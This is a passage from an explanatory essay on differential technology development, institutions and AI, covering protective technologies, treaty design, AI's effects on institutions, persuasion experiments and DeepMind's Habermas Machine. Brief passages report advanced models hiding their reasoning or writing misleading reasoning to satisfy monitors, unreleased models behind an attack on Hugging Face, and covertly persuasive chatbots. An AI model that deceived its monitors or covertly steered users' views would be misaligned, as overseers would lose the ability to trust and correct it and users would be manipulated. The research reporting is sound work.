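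### Technologies whose effects people dispute

This calculation requires knowing which technologies are protective, and Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell. A country that felt safe behind a shield against nuclear missiles, for example, might be more willing to strike first. Even vaccines, which look more clearly protective, could allow an army to spread a disease among its enemies after vaccinating its own soldiers. Some people regard deliberately cooling the climate as protection against global warming, while others fear it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it.

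Even Bostrom's original list is open to dispute. He counted surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also argued early on for superintelligence partly because he hoped it would hasten defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He still finds it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate protection, and he calls that prospect unsettling.

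Nielsen does not abandon the idea. He thinks the effects of current technologies are often reasonably clear, as with flame-retardant building materials, but that the long-term effects of new ones are hard to predict. He wants independent people with different backgrounds to reassess each line of work regularly. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree more about what would make it safer. He expects predictions to be most reliable when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are complex.

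This objection is awkward for the tools-first view, and it is more serious for tools that would improve institutions than for those that address a particular danger. A filter that blocks orders for smallpox DNA has one direct purpose, but an AI negotiator could help two governments limit weapons or help two companies fix prices.

Clancy's *When Technology Goes Bad* offers a reason for optimism even when nobody can sort technologies correctly. People who work for the common good can recruit collaborators and discuss their research openly, while those who want to cause harm usually have to hide. General progress also gives the authorities better ways to find them, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. The argument is persuasive when applied to terrorists and criminals, but much weaker for a government that builds weapons legally or a company that creates a danger by accident, since neither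 has to hide.

### Institutions that already favour safety

Nielsen also objects that societies develop protective technology well only where their institutions already reward it. He describes a "safety loop" in which visible harm leads quickly to safer products. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. The Comet never fully recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft.

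The loop works badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on people who did not buy the product. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, so households had good reason to prefer new ones that used CFCs. But no household could see its own refrigerator thinning the ozone layer, and governments had to agree to phase the chemicals out. The worst risks from AI also fall mostly on people who did not buy it.

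Nielsen therefore thinks the broader problem is getting a liberal society to strongly prioritize protective technology while keeping its liberal values. Solving it would include solving AI alignment, because such a society would fund alignment research and slow capabilities that interfered with it. It would also address the danger that one developer may align its AI while an enemy or a careless rival does not, which alignment research alone does not address.

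If Nielsen is right, differential technology development cannot replace institutional repair. A philanthropist can pay for a neglected tool without waiting for society to change its priorities, but cannot make every electricity company install it. There is some evidence that societies do change their priorities. Nielsen points out that they once introduced asbestos and leaded petrol with little oversight, and that new products in many fields now face much stricter regulation. He suspects that this caution has caused some of the slowdown in economic growth since about 1970.

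### Spillover into general AI progress

Work on a protective tool may also make AI more capable. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the size of this spillover depends on the tool. Work on an automated negotiator, for example, overlaps little with the research that makes models more powerful. Its success might attract investment to AI and speed up progress slightly, but building it would also take talented people away from other AI projects. Forethought expects the overall effect on the timing of AI progress to be very small.

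Automating research is different, because a system that can run experiments in one field may help with experiments in another. Forethought accepts that any acceleration of dangerous AI should count as a downside. That downside has to include the improvements society would have made in the extra time. The calculation above therefore has to include the hazard as well as the length of the gap.

Nielsen has argued that even some alignment research has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence and may have done harm. An often-cited example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots far more useful and popular.

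The project's benefit shrinks if companies would soon have built the same tool anyway. If the tool would have arrived only a month later without the donor's help, *p* is one month, and a spillover of more than a month makes the project harmful. Forethought therefore recommends looking for work that the market neglects or that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for cells to grow.

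Donors could also favour safer ways of building AI, such as designs that reason in readable text over those whose workings are harder to follow. Early choices may have lasting effects because later developers build on what already exists. But competing with large companies would be expensive because they spend heavily on their preferred methods. Forethought expects work on safer designs to affect general AI progress more than work on a particular application would.

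### Dangers without a good defence

The chance of disaster keeps rising if protection never arrives. At a hazard of 2% a month, it reaches about 70% after five years. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, think protection may never arrive for some technologies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they doubt that defensive acceleration can succeed against every relevant danger, because some weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

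Biological weapons are the main example. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade millions of people to take it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that this could remain true even if public institutions had far more computing power than the attacker. The extra computing power might help them design the vaccine, but they would still have to get people vaccinated.

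Deterrence might keep the peace without a good defence, as some scholars believe nuclear weapons have done. Barnett and Scher reply that threats of retaliation do not work against suicidal terrorists, who may eventually have access to advanced AI.

They accept that defensive acceleration could still avoid some risks, and it would be a mistake to reject a good defence against cyberattacks because it does nothing about biological viruses. They also suggest combining defensive acceleration with strict controls on the materials needed for dangerous technologies, which would require much more government involvement. Where defence is weakest, then, safety depends more on institutions that can stop people from obtaining weapons.

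Barnett and Scher would go further and have governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They think the halt might have to last for decades while researchers learn how to continue safely. This is differential technology development that puts most of the effort into slowing dangerous technology, and it would require far more international coordination than paying for vaccines or better software.

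### Research that is harder to speed up

AI now does a growing share of AI research, so its effect on the order of development depends partly on which research it speeds up most. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. An automated researcher can test whether a new model solves more programming problems, but it cannot as easily test whether the model is safer, because the model may have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

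Some protective work may still be easy to automate. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting, which might predict when and how people would use AI in chemical or biological attacks. If AI companies can automate forecasting before they automate the skills needed for such an attack, faster research would improve protection at each level of danger. But institutions may not speed up as much. They already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and rapid progress could push them into hasty or unenforceable rules. Chan and colleagues also think rapid progress might instead make governments pay attention.

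To see why the slowest step matters, suppose, again for illustration, that a dangerous capability is 24 months away. Protection against it needs 24 months of research, and then institutions need 12 months to approve and distribute it. The hazard during the gap is 2% a month, as before.

| What AI speeds up | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months | 21% |
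| All research, to twice the speed | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | 21% |
| All research, approval and distribution, to twice the speed | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months | 11% |
| Capabilities research to twice the speed, but protective research by only a third | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months | 30% |

Doubling the speed of all research does not shorten the gap, because institutions still need a year to approve and distribute the protection. If institutions also work twice as fast, the gap halves, even though the danger arrives a year earlier. Faster AI progress therefore need not make this danger worse if both protective research and institutions keep up.

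Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps other teams. They recommend that AI companies measure the difference, starting with staff surveys and tests of how well models do each kind of research. Experiments that randomly assign researchers to work with or without AI would be more informative but take much more effort.

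## How institutions shape AI and how AI shapes institutions

Making institutions faster or more competent reduces the danger from AI only if institutions influence how a technology turns out. The costs of acting might affect the outcome more than institutions do, or institutions might mostly adapt to whatever the technology does. AI is already changing how courts, universities and newspapers work, so AI and institutions may shape each other.

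### Two environmental treaties

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and related chemicals. Every country has since joined, and use of the chemicals it originally targeted has almost ended. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

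Institutional competence does not easily explain the difference, because many of the same institutions dealt with both problems. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that costs and benefits explain most of the difference in outcome between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. He collects estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States.

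| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same CFC cuts, made by the US alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

Cutting CFCs was well worth it for Americans even if no other country did it, mainly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad deal for them even with full compliance, though senators in 1997 did not have the later, much higher estimates of the damage from climate change.

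The costs made an agreement possible, but institutions still made a difference. The Montreal negotiators changed those costs through the treaty's design, which helped to make the agreement universal. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. In 1990, members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett emphasises this kind of design in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), arguing that a good treaty makes joining worthwhile instead of asking countries to act against their interests.

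A long pause in AI development looks more like the Kyoto Protocol than the Montreal Protocol. It would be expensive for the leading countries, and a country that paused alone might gain very little if a rival soon built the same system. In the ozone case, the United States could get 38% of the benefit by acting alone. But AI could also harm the country that develops it, and within a few years rather than a century. If leaders came to believe this, they would see much larger benefits in restraint, so better evidence of danger could partly substitute for better institutions.

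### Institutions and income

Economists have studied a similar question for decades. Rich countries tend to have good institutions. This could be because good institutions make countries rich, because rich countries can afford good institutions, or because something else produces both.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tried to separate these explanations in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). They needed something that had affected countries' institutions long ago but had no other effect on their incomes today, and they chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. About 9 in every 1,000 soldiers died each year in New Zealand, compared with 483 in Sierra Leone. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that Europeans settled where they could survive and set up institutions there that protected property, while elsewhere they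 set up institutions for extracting wealth. They argue that both kinds tended to outlast colonial rule.

The calculation first predicts each country's institutional quality from its settler death rate, then compares income with predicted rather than actual quality. This should remove any effect of income on institutions, since today's income cannot have changed death rates two centuries ago. Acemoglu and his co-authors measured institutional quality by how safe investors' property was from government seizure, on a ten-point scale. Across 64 former colonies, each extra point raised the natural logarithm of income per person by 0.94, which multiplies income by about 2.6. Chile scored about 2.2 points higher than Nigeria, which by this estimate would make it about eight times as rich. It was actually about twelve times as rich.

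The method fails if settler deaths affected today's incomes in any way other than through institutions. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and colleagues point out that settlers brought their education as well as their laws. When the economists tested schooling and institutions together, only schooling explained differences in income. They also object that the measure of institutions gives a good score to a dictator who chooses to leave investors alone, although no rule prevents him from changing his mind. They think poor countries often grow because of good policies, sometimes under dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards. South Korea, for example, grew quickly under military rule and became a democracy in 1987.

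David Albouy showed in 2012 that the settler death rates for 36 of the 64 countries came from other countries, and that the results were much weaker without the doubtful figures. Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development*, used the historical locations of missionaries to estimate the effect of schooling separately, and still found a large effect of institutions. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, but many economists still doubt that settler deaths can isolate the effect of institutions.

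If Glaeser and his colleagues are right, South Korea succeeded by pursuing education and growth first and improving its political institutions later. That is encouraging for people who expect AI to improve institutions by making societies richer and better informed. But the process took South Korea decades, and its economic growth was not at risk of getting out of control in the meantime.

### Who gains from a new technology

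Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) is about who benefits from technology rather than how much of it a country has. It argues that new technology does not automatically make most people better off, and that the result depends on who has the power to choose how to use it. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from seeds, made cotton much more profitable in the American South after 1793. Because slavery was legal, planters responded by expanding it. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

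Acemoglu and Johnson's best-known example is British industrialisation. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of the later wage growth to trade unions, wider voting rights and technologies that created new work for people. Allen puts more weight on investment, which at first could not keep up with the new machines. Both explanations fit the two periods, so the wage figures alone cannot show how much institutions contributed.

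This argument applies fairly directly to the distribution of AI's benefits. A country's tax and labour laws will affect whether office workers or shareholders gain when AI does more office work. The argument applies less well to catastrophes. A country with good institutions can become rich while its neighbour stays poor, but it cannot avoid a global disaster that its neighbour causes.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that six countries each have a leading AI developer. Five of them have a 99% chance of avoiding a global catastrophe and the sixth has a 90% chance. The chance that all six do so is 0.99⁵ × 0.90, or about 86%. Improving the five careful countries to 99.9% raises this to 90%, but improving the careless one to 99% raises it to 94%. Economic research on institutions mostly compares countries, but for catastrophic risk, the quality of the worst institutions may matter more than the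 average.

### How institutions were coping in late 2026

The rules inside AI companies are among the institutions with the most influence over AI. According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees said that executives didn't appreciate how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits above safety.

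In response, OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But the executives who made these rules can usually change them. Models can also do harm before they are released. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments have mostly produced declarations. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems on 21 September. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of AI's risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signing companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems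 down, but the French safety group CeSIA told them the agreement lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Who signed the declaration matters as much as its text. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* names six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the declaration remains open to them.

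Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is half the two years that passed between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. But if the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold during the year Guterres proposed.

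A weak declaration can lead to a strong agreement. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research and cooperation on ozone without limiting any chemicals, and it gave them a place to negotiate the limits later set by the Montreal Protocol. The United States, then the largest producer of CFCs, signed the convention from the start. The protocol could not take effect until countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it. If an AI treaty had a similar rule for AI computing power, the United States could block it alone, because it has well over a third of the world's total.

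### How AI could weaken institutions

While governments negotiate over AI, many of their agencies are starting to use it. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI, including chatbots, systems that predict behaviour and systems that make decisions automatically, will damage institutions even when people use it exactly as its makers intend.

Part of the damage is to expertise. An experienced inspector normally teaches a new one, who adapts what she learns as circumstances change. If AI does the inspector's work, the new inspector never learns it and the experienced one gets out of practice. Hartzog and Silbey think this happens whether the AI is right or wrong. If it is usually right, managers see less reason to train people. If it is wrong, fewer people know how to find and correct the mistakes.

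AI can also remove chances to question a decision. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that she has to pay more, so she cannot tell whether the rejection was justified. The employee who might have objected to the rule no longer applies it. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a computer error. They doubt that an automated system would show the same moral courage.

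Hartzog and Silbey also worry that people will work with AI instead of one another. Institutions need colleagues who can disagree and still trust each other, and chatbots that agree with everything give people little practice at this. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that leaves the recipient with more to do. Of the people who received it, 54% saw the sender as less creative than before and 42% as less trustworthy.

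Some of these problems would remain even if AI made no mistakes, because courts and tax offices are supposed to give reasons as well as reach the right answer. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that tells someone she owes $100,000 because an AI system found the debt, although nobody there knows how. Even if the figure is correct, she cannot challenge the reasoning, and her neighbour cannot tell whether the same rule applies to him.

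Schmitz and Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey quote, suggest keeping particular people accountable for each decision, making sure staff can check that the AI works, and using it only where it does not make an agency less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly tend to weaken such safeguards.

They wrote in 2025 that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to maintain now that it has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But more capable AI makes the loss of expertise more likely, since managers have even less reason to train people for work a machine does well. A bigger weakness is that their evidence is mostly surveys, news reports and imagined cases. These give reasons to expect decline but don't measure how much an institution declined after adopting AI.

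### Institutions as they are

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in 2026 that Hartzog and Silbey never make clear what they compare AI with. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they compare it with institutions as they ought to be, such as universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that hold everyone to account. Actual institutions often fall short of these ideals. A tenant facing eviction may have no lawyer, so her alternative to a chatbot's imperfect advice may be no advice.

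Perlman is right that a fair comparison has to include the people whom institutions already fail. He recommends examining particular uses of AI. Some may help, as AI has in some trials of public deliberation. But a use can help today's clients and still weaken the institution later. If chatbots take over the simple cases that young lawyers learn from, courts could serve more people this year but have fewer skilled advocates in twenty years. Comparing clients with and without a chatbot would not reveal that later harm.

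The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026. He describes Perlman's approach as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, whereas Hartzog and Silbey seem to regard the threat as severe and irreversible enough to justify precaution before the evidence is complete. Horwitz thinks institutions were already in decline before AI, and that AI is speeding up the decline. Public trust in them had been falling for years, and he sees the same loss of respect for roles and rules in a 2020 dispute at the *New York Times*, where reporters protested about the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in.

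His comparison suggests that healthy institutions might adopt AI with less damage. Hartzog and Silbey's main example of decay, the US Department of Government Efficiency, is consistent with this. In 2025, the department used AI to monitor government employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart to protect privacy. AI made this easier, but political leaders chose to do it and other institutions did not stop them. Hartzog and Silbey also say that removing AI would not necessarily repair already fragile institutions.

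### How persuasive AI is

Elections, juries and public debate all depend on people trying to change one another's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI's ability to do this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

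AI changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The strongest opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the topics and researched them in advance, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them then spent about eight hours studying the AI and lost again, by 4.1 points.

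AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Claims were persuasive whether or not they were true, and participants could barely tell which conversations contained more false ones.

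In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to canvassers who had worked for a company that raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average. Talking to the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

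### Persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments agreed to talk with someone who wanted to change their minds, which few people seek out in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to normal use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

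Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The gap between 1 and 21 points may narrow with time. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much as AI's effect did in Hackenburg's experiments, about 3 points would remain after several months. The covert chatbot might also do better on a subject that users raise more often.

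*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's persuasive success in experiments has carried over to real politics, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. Reach may explain much of this gap, because advertisements can be shown to people who are watching something else, while a chatbot can only persuade people who choose to talk to it.

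A small effect could still matter if it favoured one side. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so across a country the changes would largely cancel out. If a company with 100 million adult users made its chatbot favour one party and persuaded 1% of them, a million people would change their minds. Several recent US presidential elections would have gone the other way if far fewer than a million people in the right states had voted differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive models, the companies that build them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

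AI could change politics even if it doesn't become more persuasive. The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI will make citizens' ballot initiatives cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft laws and help organise signature collection. More groups could put proposals to a vote, but voters would have less time to consider each one. The effort of collecting signatures by hand currently filters out proposals with little support, so countries that want to keep this filter might have to require more signatures.

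### What "first" means when influence runs both ways

Rules can also reduce AI's power to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier research. Before the chat, some participants read a card with the chatbot's exact instructions and a warning that it was meant to persuade them. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue, while a simple label had little effect. A law requiring the detailed warning might therefore protect voters much better than one requiring only a label.

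Legislatures affect which AI systems companies offer, those systems affect what voters and officials believe, and voters and officials influence the next set of rules. Neither institutions nor AI is the first cause in this loop. It still makes sense to ask whether to repair institutions before advancing AI, but the answer can depend on the rule and the use of AI.

Sometimes a rule has to be in place before AI is adopted because it may not work if introduced later. Suppose an agency uses AI to assess 1,000 benefit claims a month and requires experienced staff to assess 60 of them at random as well. If the AI gets 5% of all claims wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This rule would cost little and keep some of the staff in practice. But if the agency introduces it five years after letting its experienced staff go, nobody may be left who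 can do the checking. Limits on who can command powerful AI also have to come first, since a group that had already used it to seize power could ignore them.

In other cases the technology has to come first. Researchers needed a persuasive chatbot to test before they could discover that a label does much less than a detailed warning. A legislature regulating chatbots ten years ago would probably have required the label and might have believed that this solved the problem.

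The influence that AI and institutions have on each other weakens the case for treating institutional repair as a single stage to finish before AI advances. Repair still cannot wait, because AI changes faster than institutions do. Companies release new models every few months, while legislatures often take years to pass a law. For the next few years, the most important rules will mostly be those that already exist or that a government or company can adopt quickly.

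The ozone negotiations show how rules and technology can advance together. The Montreal Protocol originally required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, at a time when many uses had no good substitute. The prospect of limits gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and as these improved, governments found it easier to agree on a complete phase-out. An AI agreement could begin with incident reports and outside testing, then add limits as inspectors learned to verify compliance. But it would need a way to tighten the rules every few months rather than every few years, and the United States and China would have to join.

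## Experiments on AI-mediated deliberation

If an AI agreement is to tighten its rules every few months, governments will have to consult their publics much faster than they do now. In the early 2000s, patients, doctors and advocates in the United States began a consultation about who should get a donated kidney first. People on all sides praised the resulting ten-factor formula, but the process took 20 years (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, 2026).

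Several research groups have built AI tools to help people deliberate and tested them in randomised experiments. The tools often help people agree or have better discussions, but there is much less evidence that they help people make better decisions.

### Participation, equality and deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, argues that democracies have three goals that are hard to reach together: getting as many people as possible to take part, counting everyone's voice equally, and having people think carefully about the issue. He calls this a trilemma because achieving two of the goals usually means giving up some of the third.

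A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote, but most of them spend little time studying the question. An online forum lets anyone join a long discussion, but people who have more time or are better organised can dominate it. A citizens' assembly treats its members equally and gives them several weekends to study, but may have only 40 members.

Careful discussion is hard to extend to large groups because listening takes time. A meeting where ten people each speak for six minutes lasts an hour, but with a thousand people it would last 100 hours. An AI system could read all thousand contributions and give each person a page to respond to, so it might ease the trilemma between deliberation, participation and equality. But some people would stay away from a discussion run by AI, and if they differed from those who joined, the gain in participation would reduce equality.

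### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known tool of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues modelled it on mediators who meet each party privately and then propose something they might all accept (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

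A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion (65 words on average). A language model uses these opinions to generate 16 candidate statements for the whole group. DeepMind trained this model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

A smaller "reward model" then scores each candidate statement for each person, predicting how much they would agree with it based on what they wrote. DeepMind trained it on earlier participants' rankings. The probability that a person prefers a statement with score *r₁* to one with score *r₂* is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means 95%. The scores give a predicted ranking for each person, which lets the system simulate an election before anyone has seen a statement.

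The system counts these rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. For example, statement A might lower the voting age for all elections, B might keep it at 18, and C might lower it for local elections only. Two people rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. C beats A by 3 votes to 2, because B's two supporters and C's one supporter all prefer C to A. C also beats B by 3 to 2. The method therefore chooses C, although only one person ranks it first and it would come last if people voted only for their favourite.

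The method therefore suits a mediator, who wants something most people can accept. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

People can still gain from dishonesty. If A's two supporters pretend that C is their last choice, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2, so each statement loses to another. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. B's win over C has four votes behind it, whereas C's only chain to B goes through A and has three, so C is eliminated. A and B tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, A's supporters have traded a certain compromise for an even chance of getting their favourite or their least favourite.

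The system runs the simulated election several times to produce a short list. Each group saw four statements in one of DeepMind's trials, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which uses data from that trial. The participants rank the statements themselves, and the same voting method picks a winner. Each person then privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates, the group votes again, and each person chooses between the winning original and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

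An error in the reward model could affect the result. If it wrongly predicted that C's one supporter would rank A first and C second, A would win the simulated election by 3 to 2. The group can only choose among the statements it sees, so it might never learn that C existed. The model may be more likely to mispredict the rankings of people who write in dialect or struggle to express themselves, and giving everyone an equal vote would not protect them.

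### What the Habermas Machine achieved

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, most of whom they recruited online. To compare the AI mediator with human ones, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The human mediators were trained and promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

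The machine's statements were longer than the human-written ones (126 words compared with 105), but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine did modestly better than amateurs, and its bigger practical advantage is speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while people took several minutes.

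The critiques also helped. In the three main rounds of testing, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of choices. To test whether people simply liked a statement more after working on it, the researchers asked another 245 people to compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. The groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

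Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60, and an evenly divided group scores 0. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after people used the machine. In a group of five, one person changing sides can turn a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split and raise the score from 20 to 60, so an average gain of 8 points is equivalent to one such change in every five groups. In one of the main rounds of testing, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

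When another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, their groups were no less divided afterwards. But opinions also converged when a human mediator wrote the statement that the group preferred. Private mediation may therefore explain much of the convergence, with AI making it cheap enough to use widely.

A mediator could also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. The researchers tested for this by placing every opinion and statement on a scale from "no" to "yes" and estimating how much each side had influenced the statements. The minority made up 29% of each group on average, and its opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statement and 36% after the critiques. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

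Two hundred of the participants were a representative sample of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met as a virtual citizens' assembly for three one-hour sessions in 2023. The main results held for this sample too. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
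|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Shifts on other issues went both left and right, and the researchers found no sign that biased statements had caused them, though their test could have missed a small bias. The assembly heard no experts, such as a criminologist who could explain the effects of releasing prisoners. Every group used the machine, so the results do not show what the participants would have concluded in an ordinary assembly.

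The participants also had little to lose by agreeing. A diplomat who endorses a compromise on AI may have to give up something valuable and defend the decision at home. An 8-point gain among strangers is therefore weak evidence that the same tool would help rival governments agree.

### Agreement without conversation

People who use the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this is not deliberation. He thinks people learn what others value through disagreement and emotion, which the machine removes. DeepMind measured whether people endorsed the machine's statements, but not whether they came to trust, respect or understand their opponents.

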